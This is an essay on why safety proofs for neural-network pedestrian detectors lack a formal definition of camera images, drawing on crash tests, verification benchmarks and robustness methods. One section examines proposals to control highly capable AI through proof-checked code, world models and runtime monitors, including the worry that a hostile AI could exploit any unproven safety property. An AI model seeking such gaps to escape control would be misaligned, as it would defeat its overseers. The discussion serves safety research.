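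The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The strips help human drivers recognise the movement of a walking body. Street lighting at the crosswalk was off, at 10 lux, or at 20 lux, the level the US Federal Highway Administration recommends.

Over 167 trials, the Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. The Honda never slowed for the jacket or the strips, although under street lighting it did slow for plain black and plain white clothes. The Mazda never slowed for the strips, but did for the other three outfits. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have made the mannequin look like separate pieces instead of a whole person, but they did not test this. They conclude that either the hardware is insufficient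 or the algorithms are "too brittle" to cope with variations in how pedestrians look.

Road workers wear strips on bright fluorescent fabric, and Kidd and Spivey left open whether this would avoid the problem. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) supplies a partial answer. AAA, the American motorists' association, tested four cars at the same speed, with five runs per condition. In the dark with ordinary clothing, the cars avoided the mannequin in 12 of 20 runs. In 2019, earlier versions of the same models had avoided it in none. With high-visibility workwear the total barely changed, to 13 of 20, but the individual cars moved in different directions:

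| Car | Avoided at night, ordinary clothing | Avoided at night, high-visibility workwear |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With only five runs, a difference of one or two could be chance. The Honda result is more convincing than the others because the car neither warned nor braked in any of the five workwear runs, and a different Honda had failed with reflective clothing in the IIHS tests. In daylight, the Accord avoided the mannequin every time in both outfits.

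These tests measure whole braking systems, so they cannot show how much of each failure came from the camera network. They also show that people are poor judges of which images are difficult. An engineer listing hard cases for a proof would probably include dark clothes at night, but might well leave out reflective clothes because they seem easy to detect.

### Why a list of conditions is not a set of images

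If each condition had its own fixed effect, engineers could study fog, darkness and clothing separately and add up the results. The IIHS figures for the Mazda show that this does not work. They give the average reduction in speed before impact, with dipped headlights:

| Outfit | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
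| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Brighter street lighting helped greatly with black clothes, slightly with the jacket and not at all with the strips. With white clothes, the reduction averaged 34% and hardly depended on the lighting. Each figure comes from at most six runs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the effect of lighting clearly depends on the clothing, and the two effects cannot simply be added together.

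Physics gives reasons to expect such interactions. By day, airlight comes mainly from the sky and is fairly even. At night it comes from headlights and street lamps, so the fog model in *AutoWeather4D* (2026) adds up the scattered light from every lamp in the scene. Each lamp has a glow around it that depends on its position, so darkening an image of daytime fog does not reproduce fog at night. Cameras also need longer exposures in the dark, which turn raindrops into longer streaks, and wet roads reflect the headlights. Rain at night was the hardest of the five combinations of weather and time of day in *CD-FKD* (2026), a paper on training detectors for unfamiliar conditions.

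Because conditions interact, testers have to examine combinations of them, and each added condition multiplies the number of combinations. Kidd and Spivey needed 24 combinations to cover three lighting levels, four outfits and two walking directions. Ten factors with five levels each would give almost 10 million combinations, which would still leave out all the values between the levels.

A proof could in principle cover whole ranges at once, as the ACAS Xu proofs did, if the ranges described the network's inputs. An operational design domain might include "light rain at dusk". This is easy to make precise: rainfall below 2.5 millimetres per hour, and the sun between 0 and 6 degrees below the horizon. Call the set of scene parameters that meet these conditions S. The input specification for the camera network would then be:

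Φ(x): there are an s in S and an e in E such that x = g(s, e)

S is now exact, but the formula also needs g, the whole process from scene to pixels, and E, the permitted values of everything the list does not mention. Rendering software can approximate g, but E has no obvious boundary. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* likewise treats a perception system's output as a function of the vehicle's state and its environment. It acknowledges that finding every environmental factor that matters can be complex, and assumes that experts will name the dominant ones.

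If the experts leave out reflective strips, the proof does not cover people who wear them. Leaving E unrestricted does not help either, because Φ would then include almost all of pixel space. For example, the lorry ahead might carry an advertising screen that fills the camera's view and can show any picture.

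## Why does the missing definition stop a safety proof?

A proof about a camera network covers the images that someone has described to the verifier, but the car has to cope with the images its camera delivers. Call the described set S and the set of operating images O. The argument that the network is safe in use then has three steps:

1. For every x in S, the output N(x) is acceptable.
2. Every image in O is also in S.
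3. So for every x in O, the output N(x) is acceptable.

A verifier checks only step 1. Nobody can prove step 2, O ⊆ S, because O has no formal description. Testing can disprove step 2 by finding one camera image outside S, but it can't prove that every future image will be inside.

S doesn't have to equal O, since a larger set would also do. This suggests writing down something generous and avoiding an exact description of O. The limit on this is that the network must behave acceptably on the whole of S. If G is the set of all images on which its output is acceptable, the argument needs

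O ⊆ S ⊆ G

If the network is safe in use, G itself is a suitable S. But choosing S = G makes the verifier's part trivial and leaves open the original question of whether O ⊆ G. S helps only if people can read its description and see why it should contain O. The ACAS Xu inequalities meet this condition because anyone can see which distances and speeds they include.

### A robot with five pixels

An invented example shows what goes wrong with each way of choosing S. A small robot follows a white line on a dark floor. Its camera delivers a row of five brightness values, x₁ to x₅, each between 0 and 1. The line fills exactly one pixel, which has the value 1, and the floor pixels have values between 0 and 0.1. A network with a single layer estimates the line's position, from −2 at the far left to 2 at the far right, and the robot steers by the result:

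N(x) = −2x₁ − x₂ + x₄ + 2x₅

The robot tips over if N(x) goes above 2.2 or below −2.2. On the images just described, N(x) reaches its maximum of 2.1 when the line is at the far right and x₄ = 0.1. By symmetry, its minimum is −2.1, so the robot is safe. Now suppose the engineer has no description of the operating images, as with a pedestrian detector, and must choose S in some other way.

If the engineer chooses **all of pixel space**, the set certainly contains O, but the verifier returns the counterexample (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), for which N(x) = 3. The engineer rejects it because the line is only one pixel wide, just as the experts in the study by Cheng and colleagues rejected pictures without texture. Rejecting it does not produce a proof, because if the engineer excludes this one array, the verifier can return (0, 0, 0, 0.99, 1) instead. To exclude all such arrays, the engineer needs a condition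 that describes them, and nobody knows how to write one for real images. Cheng and colleagues add that useful results are hard to get when every input can take its full range, whichever kind of over-approximation the verifier uses.

The engineer may also be wrong to reject the counterexample, because the camera could produce exactly (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) where two lines meet or where someone has dropped a sheet of paper. An expert who calls a counterexample unrealistic is relying on a personal idea of O, since nobody has written down a definition.

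The engineer can define **a small set around a known image** by taking (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and letting each pixel change by up to 0.1. N(x) then stays between −0.3 and 0.3, so the proof succeeds immediately, but it covers only images with the line in the middle. Four more such proofs would cover this robot's other line positions. A road camera has no such short list of positions, and even a slight turn of the camera can take the image out of the set.

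The engineer can try to learn S from data by recording a thousand images and looking for limits that all of them satisfy. The lowest and highest values of each pixel don't help, because the line crosses every pixel at some point and S again becomes nearly all of pixel space. The engineer therefore adds a condition that the sum of neighbouring pixels can't exceed 1.1, the highest sum in the recorded images. The largest possible N(x) is now 2.1, and the proof succeeds. Later the robot reaches a junction, the camera delivers (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), and the robot tips over. The proof was correct for every image in S, but S excluded this one because the thousand images came from a floor without junctions.

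Cheng and colleagues built a set in much the same way for the Audi network, using the values of neurons near the output instead of pixels. Their images came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes. They too found that recording only each neuron's minimum and maximum often gave too coarse a set, so in some cases they also recorded the differences between adjacent neurons. The set contains every value the training images produced, but it may leave out values that other images would produce. Whether it covers the images the car will meet is a statistical question about how representative the recordings are.

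To deal with this, they propose a runtime monitor, a program that checks each new image while the car is driving and warns if its neuron values fall outside S. On the robot, the monitor would add up neighbouring pixels and raise an alarm at the junction. Any image that passes the check is in S, so the proof applies to it and nobody has to assume O ⊆ S. However, the system needs something safe to do after an alarm. The robot can stop, but a car on a motorway can't always do so safely. A monitor also computes its check from the values it reads, so it can't check whether the image contains a pedestrian unless someone first defines that in terms of those values.

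### The correct answer has no formula either

Preventing the robot from tipping over only requires a limit on the output. Suppose the engineer also wants to prove that the network finds the line, with an error of at most 0.3:

for every x in S, |N(x) − p| ≤ 0.3

Here p is the line's true position. The network meets this requirement on the clean images described above. But p is part of the ground truth, meaning what is really in the scene, and x has no entry for it. Even a verifier with a complete list of the operating images could only compute N(x) for each one, because it would have no value of p to compare it with.

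The engineer could fill the gap by defining p as the position of the brightest pixel. The verifier could then prove the requirement for the clean images. But suppose the robot reaches a spot where the line has worn away and a lamp is reflected at the far right, so the camera produces (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). By the engineer's definition, the line is at the far right. The network outputs 2, which meets the requirement, and the robot steers toward the reflection.

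The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu et al., 2025) describes the same difficulty for lane-keeping cars. According to the survey, it is unrealistic to specify lane markings by pixel colours, but easy to require that the estimated distance to the centre of the lane be close to the true distance. Because that requirement relates the network's output to the ground truth behind the image, not to the image itself, the survey concludes that tools for verifying neural networks cannot prove it.

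Engineers can still write requirements that don't mention the ground truth, such as a limit on the output or a rule that similar images get the same answer. But a pedestrian detector that answers "no" to every image would satisfy that rule.

### The gap in a proof about the whole car

Of the two parts of pedestrian safety that Girard-Satabin and colleagues separated, ordinary physics is enough to prove the second, avoiding every detected pedestrian. Take a car travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, towards a person standing in its path. If it needs 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it stops in just over 12 metres:

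11.1 × 0.3 + 11.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 3.3 + 8.8

Suppose the car reacts when the reported distance falls to 15 metres. It then stops in time, provided that the network reports the person early enough and overestimates the distance by no more than about 2.8 metres. An engineer can prove this for all speeds up to 40 km/h and all road surfaces with enough grip. But the proof assumes that the network reports pedestrians correctly, and nobody can write that assumption down for a verifier as a statement about images.

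If the detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred, a flawless proof about braking does not apply to that person. It also would not have covered Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle killed in Tempe in 2018. One response is to state the missing premise explicitly, as a contract on what the network reports. The rest of the car can then be verified assuming the contract holds, although that assumption still needs its own evidence.

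### Would a faster verifier help?

Cheng and colleagues treat specification and scalability as two separate problems. The scalability problem is that large networks are difficult to verify in a reasonable time. According to Mitra and colleagues, networks can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic, state-of-the-art ones. Either problem can leave an engineer without a proof, so the two are easy to confuse.

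A verifier that answered every query instantly would settle the ACAS Xu cases that timed out, but the engineer with the pedestrian detector would still have no input condition to give it. If the engineer gave it all of pixel space, it would return an unrealistic counterexample immediately instead of after a week.

Faster verification would help somewhat, because the engineer could try many candidate sets and find out how far each can grow before the proof fails. This would show where the network stops behaving acceptably, which is the boundary of G, but it would give no information about O. Nor could a person remove the bad counterexamples one at a time, because there are far too many to judge. Even with an exact definition of the images with pedestrians, many networks would still be too large to verify.

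### Plans for AI with mathematical guarantees

Some researchers want to use proofs to control AI far more capable than a pedestrian detector. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose hardware that runs only programs with a proof of safety. Their main argument is that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Finding a proof may take a powerful AI, but a short, simple program can check it, so people don't need to trust the AI that found it.

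They divide the work into four steps: discover an algorithm, write a specification, generate code that meets it, and prove that the code does so. They call the last two steps the "really hard" ones at present and leave the specification to people, with help from AI. This seems a fair account of the difficulty for software that controls access to a computer. For perception, the work stops at the second step because the images a network sees have no formal specification.

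Tegmark and Omohundro expect that AI would extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, so the deployed programs would generally not be neural networks. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example. An automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and produced Python code for the same task. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

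But everyone knows what correct addition is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this kind of extraction among its research priorities and illustrates its limits with a physicist who could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm they had discovered, but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother. Even if a tool did turn a pedestrian detector into readable code, the engineer would still have to state what to prove about it.

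Tegmark and Omohundro also appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find it. But the theorem applies to sentences in a formal language, and "The car detects every pedestrian" is not one until someone has defined its terms.

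They do list "provably valid sensors" among the open challenges. They worry that someone might hack a video camera and alter its stream, and they suggest checking several sensors against each other and using cryptographic signatures. A signature could establish that an image came from a particular camera, but not whether the image shows a pedestrian.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general plan. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as Sanjit Seshia, who had earlier written about how hard perception is to specify, and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex. The plan has three components:

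- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

The world model must include every potential effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate these effects. This is the same condition, O ⊆ S, applied to the world instead of images.

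Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom, and it resembles the set learned from data. Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank near the top. The highest level has no world model and requires the system to be safe in every possible world, which corresponds to choosing all of pixel space. They suggest one might treat sensors at this level. Taken literally, this would require a car to be safe whatever its camera delivered, even an image of an empty road when someone is standing there. A car could meet that requirement only if its safety did not depend on the camera.

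A better answer for object detection is to specify the safety of the whole vehicle, even when nobody can formalise what its detector should do. A pedestrian's position is a variable in a world model, so the rule "never touch a pedestrian" can be stated without defining a pedestrian in pixels. But the proof still has to establish what the network will output when a pedestrian stands at a given position. The world model must therefore include how a scene becomes an image, along with the clothing, dirt, reflections and other factors that nobody has listed.

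### Can a proof reach from the sensor to the world?

Critics of these plans object that mathematical proofs are about symbols, not the physical objects involved in accidents. A guarantee about a car applies only to a model of the car and its surroundings, and someone has to establish by other means that the model fits. This is especially hard with cameras because everything else in the model depends on the facts they supply. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk giving his personal views, that he likes formal verification but that many papers "substantially over-claim".

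Young makes the stronger claim, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits as well as practical ones. One result is that even simplified forms of what Young calls semantic self-verification are NP-complete. This alone does not show that verification is hopeless, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and researchers still used Reluplex to prove useful properties of ACAS Xu. NP-completeness results concern how long a check may take once there is a definite property to check.

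Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a camera that takes ten pictures a second, an hour's driving is 36,000 steps. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee for that hour is

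(1 − 0.000001)³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.965

That leaves a possible failure rate of 3.5% per hour. Reducing it to one in a million would require an ε of about one in 36 billion. The formula is correct, but it doesn't supply ε. For perception, that value would have to come from testing or from further assumptions about the images, so the failure rate remains uncertain.

Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This may be true, but it doesn't follow that people could read and check such a model. Humans recognise pedestrians well enough to drive, but nobody has been able to write down how they do it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and interpretability may similarly conflict in models of human behaviour, and suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting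 one. For images, that again means choosing a set large enough to contain the images that occur and small enough for the proof to succeed.

The third reply is more convincing. Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world. Road testing, for example, assumes that future conditions will resemble those of the test. A world model makes such assumptions explicit. If an engineer writes "this proof assumes that no image falls outside S", a regulator can question that specific assumption. The reply is a reason to think proofs are no worse than the alternatives, but their guarantee is still conditional.

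Proponents also appeal to physics. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physical theories are accurate enough within certain domains for proofs to rely on them. But they add that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough, because the outcome also depends on starting conditions that have to be learned from observation. In a street scene, those conditions include what everyone is wearing.

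In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the assumptions about the operational design domain still hold, and a backup system with a simpler safety specification takes over if the assumptions fail. They recognise that switching off the controller of a moving car would be unsafe. But according to Mitra and colleagues, a car cannot accurately observe everything in the formal description of its domain, such as the true positions of other vehicles. They describe a method that learns to predict, from what the car can observe, whether it is still inside its domain. Such a monitor can reduce the risk, but it also relies on perception.

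The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder with which Dalrymple was affiliated, began funding the approach in 2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. In 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described sound abstractions of physical laws as "challenging to construct".

The two sides are closer on perception than their papers' titles suggest. Tegmark and Omohundro list reliable sensors as unsolved, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be no way to formalise correct object detection. Both papers recommend starting with easier targets, such as computers that nobody can enter without valid credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. In these cases, a program can compare the inputs, which are passwords and DNA sequences, exactly with a written rule.

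## What do verifiers prove about image networks instead?

Verifiers mostly prove local robustness, which means that a network's answer stays the same when one known picture changes slightly. An engineer can state this property with a picture, a label and a limit on how much each pixel value may change, without formally describing what the picture shows.

### One image and a distance

Let x⁰ be the known image and c the label that the network gives it. The network computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. It is locally robust at x⁰ with radius ε if

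for every x, if |xₖ − x⁰ₖ| ≤ ε for every pixel value k, then score_c(x) > score_j(x) for every other label j.

The L∞ distance between two arrays is the largest difference in any single pixel value, so the input condition covers every array within an L∞ distance of ε from x⁰. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the condition consists of 301,056 simple inequalities, two per pixel value. Every verifier accepts inequalities of this kind.

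In Ren and colleagues' version, c is the label the network itself assigns to x⁰. A network that mislabels a pedestrian as a tree can therefore still be robust on that image. To exclude such errors, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain how the field settled on this property. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input designed to make a network answer wrongly. That definition is hard to work with because judging whether an answer is wrong requires an oracle, such as a person who knows the right label. Researchers therefore considered only small changes to labelled images and assumed that such changes never alter the right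 label. Under that assumption, every image in the neighbourhood of x⁰ has the same label as x⁰, so nobody has to consult the oracle again.

### Bounds on a two-pixel network

Bound propagation, the technique behind most of these proofs, is easy to follow on a picture with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2. Suppose a network answers "yes" when this score is positive:

score = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1

For the original picture the score is 0.3. Bound propagation gives these ranges:

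| Quantity | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.8 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.8 |
| score | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

With changes up to 0.1, the score stays positive, which proves that the answer remains "yes". With changes up to 0.2, the score can fall to −0.1, and the picture (0.4, 0.4) produces that score, so the property is false. With changes up to ε, the lowest score is 0.3 − 2ε, so the proof succeeds for any ε below 0.15.

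The ranges here are exact because each pixel enters the calculation only once. In the network from Bollig's notes that computes the maximum of two inputs, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), the second pixel enters three times. For pixel changes up to 0.1, the first term lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the second lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the third is 0. Adding these ranges gives 0.3 to 0.9, although the true maximum lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The upper end is too high because the calculation used the lowest x₂ in the first term and the highest x₂ in the second.

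Better tools carry formulas from layer to layer instead of plain ranges. In this example, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ are both positive throughout, so the first two terms are x₁ − x₂ and x₂. They add up to x₁, and the range is exact again. This is harder when the input z of a ReLU can have either sign, so the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. If z runs from −0.2 to 0.6, the upper line is 0.75z + 0.15, which touches the ReLU at both ends, and the lower line is αz for some α between 0 and 1. Any such α gives a sound bound, and Ren and colleagues describe how recent tools search for the α that gives the tightest bound on the final score.

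### What the 2026 competition verified

The verification competition VNN-COMP, which has run every year since 2020, shows how far these methods now reach. In 2026 the winner was α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines linear bounds with branch and bound. According to Ladner and colleagues, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Many of those have nothing to do with images. Its results on six sets of queries about image classifiers were:

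| Queries | Parameters in the network | Property proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs, 200 classes) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 with vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
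| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects, moving camera) | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |

The VGGNet16 row covers only 18 queries, some of which let just one pixel change, although the network reads the same 224-by-224 colour pictures as the pedestrian detector discussed earlier. The vision transformers, by contrast, had to be cut down so far to make verification possible that they label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

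The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues do not explain the gap. ACT's result is hard to check because the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one such answer, including the winner, which gave one.

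Two of the three traffic-sign networks recognise more than 95% of German test signs, yet no tool proved any of the 45 queries.

These figures don't measure the share of ordinary images a network handles robustly, because the designers often chose hard queries on purpose. For CIFAR-100, they left out images that a simpler method could verify. One benchmark has figures for whole test sets. Its networks were trained to be both robust and easy to verify, and α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. With ε = 2/255, one CIFAR-10 network labelled 84% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66%. A network of the same design, trained for ε = 8/255, labelled 57% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35%. Training for robustness against larger changes evidently lowers ordinary accuracy a lot.

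Second place went to Vibecheck, which its two developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Good verifiers are becoming easier to build, but the properties they are used to check have changed much less. Ladner and colleagues describe twelve benchmarks that involve image networks, not counting those meant to test the verifiers themselves. Ten of the twelve require only that a classification or detection survive some change to a given image. These ten include the one benchmark with an object detector, which requires only that at least one box still find the object.

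In one of the two exceptions, the verifier checks whether a second network's estimate of the distance to a car in a generated picture matches the requested distance. In the other, it checks whether the output of a controller for a taxiing aircraft stays close to that of a simpler formula. In both, a trained image generator replaces the camera, so the verifier's inputs are only four or five numbers.

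### Images that no neighbourhood reaches

A robustness proof covers images close to one that somebody has collected. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) call this practice "data as specification" and compare it to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples but fails on new ones.

They measured the problem on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, with brightness from 0 to 1. One test picture of a 1 lay at a distance of 0.53 from the nearest training picture. An adversarial example that the network classified as an 8 lay only 0.2 from the same training picture. Any true robustness claim about the training picture must stop before 0.2, so it can't cover the test picture. Any two pictures of the same digit were much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 competition, and neighbourhoods of the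 training pictures covered 0% of the test pictures.

The distances are so large because the L∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. Moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel turns some dark pixel almost white. The same happens at the edge of a coat when a camera turns by one degree.

Running the verifier on each new image as it arrives would remove the gap between collected and new images. However, the verifier had up to 100 seconds per image in the CIFAR-100 queries, and the proof would still show only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

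### Proofs that require the wrong answer

The assumption that small changes never alter the right label can also be false. When it is, local robustness requires the network to make a mistake.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for such cases in MNIST. For a given digit, their program found the closest picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original towards it as far as the limit allowed. They also altered some pictures by hand. They then asked people to label the results and counted a picture as a success when more than 70% agreed on a new label. With changes of up to 0.3, 21% of the automatic pictures and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. With changes of up to 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

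They then tested the pictures on a network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes up to 0.4. The network's answers matched people's on 60% of the pictures made automatically and 12% of those made by hand. The proofs were correct, since they guaranteed that the network would keep its original answer, and it did so even when the changed picture showed a different digit.

This result is from 2020 and uses a very large radius of 0.4, when a change of 0.5 can turn any picture uniform grey. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was then the only image task for which anyone had trained networks to withstand changes that large. A change of 8/255, the usual limit for colour photographs, rarely alters what a clear photograph shows.

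In a photograph taken in fog, however, small changes can erase a pedestrian. In the earlier calculation for fog with a visibility of 78 metres, the pedestrian's coat and the wall behind it differed by only 0.054. Brightening the coat by 0.027 and darkening the wall by 0.027 makes them identical, and both changes are within 8/255. A detector robust at that radius would still have to report a pedestrian after every visible trace had gone. Requiring robustness only for clear pictures avoids this, but then the proofs do not cover the pictures in which people are hardest to see.

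Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an ideal measure of distance between images is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Under such a measure, every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. A program could then keep one example of each label and classify every new image without error by giving it the label of the nearest example. This argument resembles the circularity argument about defining "pedestrian" and has the same limit.

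### Defining a digit by the neurons it activates

Geng and colleagues propose to describe the inputs by what happens inside the network instead of by pixel distance. Each ReLU neuron is either active, with a positive output, or inactive, with an output of zero. Pictures of the same digit may be far apart in pixel space and still activate mostly the same neurons. The method is simple:

1. Run all training pictures of a 1 through the network and record which neurons are active for each.
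2. Keep the neurons that are active for at least 99% of these pictures, and those that are inactive for at least 99%. Ignore the others.
3. Ask a verifier whether every array in pixel space that puts the kept neurons in their usual states receives the label 1.

The kept neurons and their states form an activation pattern. Fixing these states also makes the proof easier, because the verifier no longer has to split into cases at each of those ReLUs.

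For the digit 1, the verifier proved the property over all of pixel space. The pattern covered 959 of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1, or 84%, while neighbourhoods of training pictures covered 0%. Geng and colleagues say the pattern serves "to some extent" as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in MNIST. The patterns for the other digits covered 71% to 82% of their test pictures, and no picture can follow the patterns of two digits.

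The results depend heavily on the 99% threshold. At 100%, the pattern for 1 covered 99% of the test pictures, but it was so loose that the verifier found counterexamples within 0.2 of a single training picture. At 90%, the pattern covered only 11% of the test pictures.

On CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues used the idea in a weaker form, combining patterns with neighbourhoods. They took seven images at which the network was known not to be robust and added a 90% pattern as a condition. They could then verify three of the seven at a radius of 0.12, ten times the original radius. Each proof excluded only one wrong label.

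The more serious limitation is that an engineer extracts the pattern from the network being checked, so the proof connects the network's inner state to its output but doesn't test whether that state matches the world. If a pedestrian in reflective strips activates the neurons that normally respond to a fence, the picture fits the pattern for "fence", and the proof guarantees the answer "fence". Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that many arrays that look like nothing fit the patterns.

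A picture that follows no pattern, like 16% of the test pictures of a 1, gets no guarantee. But a program can detect such pictures while the network is running, with almost no extra computation, because the network already computes the neuron states to produce its answer. The runtime monitor that Cheng and colleagues proposed for the Audi network works in much the same way.

### Turning, brightening and blurring a picture

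Engineers can also verify a network on images that differ more from a known image by restricting the changes to ones that cameras and weather produce. They describe the change with one or two numbers, such as an angle or an amount of blur, instead of letting every pixel vary independently.

The proof for the two-pixel network failed when each pixel could change by 0.2, but it succeeds if the only change allowed is to make the whole picture brighter or darker by an amount b. The pixels are then 0.6 + b and 0.2 + b, so their difference is always 0.4 and the score is always 0.3. The counterexample (0.4, 0.4) is ruled out because no change in brightness produces it.

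Blur does produce the picture (0.4, 0.4). If a blur of strength m mixes each pixel with its neighbour, the pixels become 0.6 − 0.4m and 0.2 + 0.4m. The score is then 0.3 − 0.8m until the pixels become equal at m = 0.5, where both are 0.4. The answer therefore stays "yes" for every m below 0.375.

These proofs work only if the verifier takes into account that both pixels depend on the same number. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes how a tool called Semantify-NN does this for rotation, shifts and changes of colour. It builds the transformation's parameters into the network as its inputs, so a standard robustness verifier can complete the proof.

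Brightness is easy because each pixel is a linear function of b. When a picture rotates, the brightness of a pixel rises and falls irregularly with the angle as different parts of the scene pass across it. A common solution combines straight-line bounds with a technique called Lipschitz optimisation:

1. For each pixel, compute the brightness at a number of sample angles, and find one straight line that lies above all these values and another that lies below them.
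2. Make sure that the lines also hold between the samples. This requires a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a quantity can change. If the gap between the brightness and the upper line changes by at most 0.1 per degree, and the samples are 0.2 degrees apart, then no angle is more than 0.1 degrees from a sample. The brightness can exceed the line by at most 0.01, so raising the line by 0.01 makes it a guaranteed bound.
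3. Give the lines to the verifier, which treats the angle as the only input and each pixel as lying between two formulas in that angle.

Finer sampling gives tighter lines but takes longer. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, improves both parts of the method for rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts. The researchers also moved the computation to graphics processors, and they report more precise and efficient certification than with earlier tools.

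*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends the approach to a camera that moves in three dimensions. A homography is the formula that converts one view of a flat surface into another. The paper tested networks from the verification competition on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives the percentage of cases in which the verifier proved that the label stays the same over the whole range:

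| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways), 0 to 5 degrees | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (up or down), 0 to 5 degrees | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (left or right), 0 to 5 degrees | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Shift along the x axis, 0 to 1 metre | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Shift along the y axis, 0 to 1 metre | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Shift along the z axis, 0 to 1 metre | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Five degrees is far outside the usual pixel bounds, so the successes are real progress. The zeros for traffic signs are harder to interpret. The paper takes them as further evidence that these networks are not robust, which fits the many counterexamples in the competition. But the verifier also timed out 178 times on the traffic signs.

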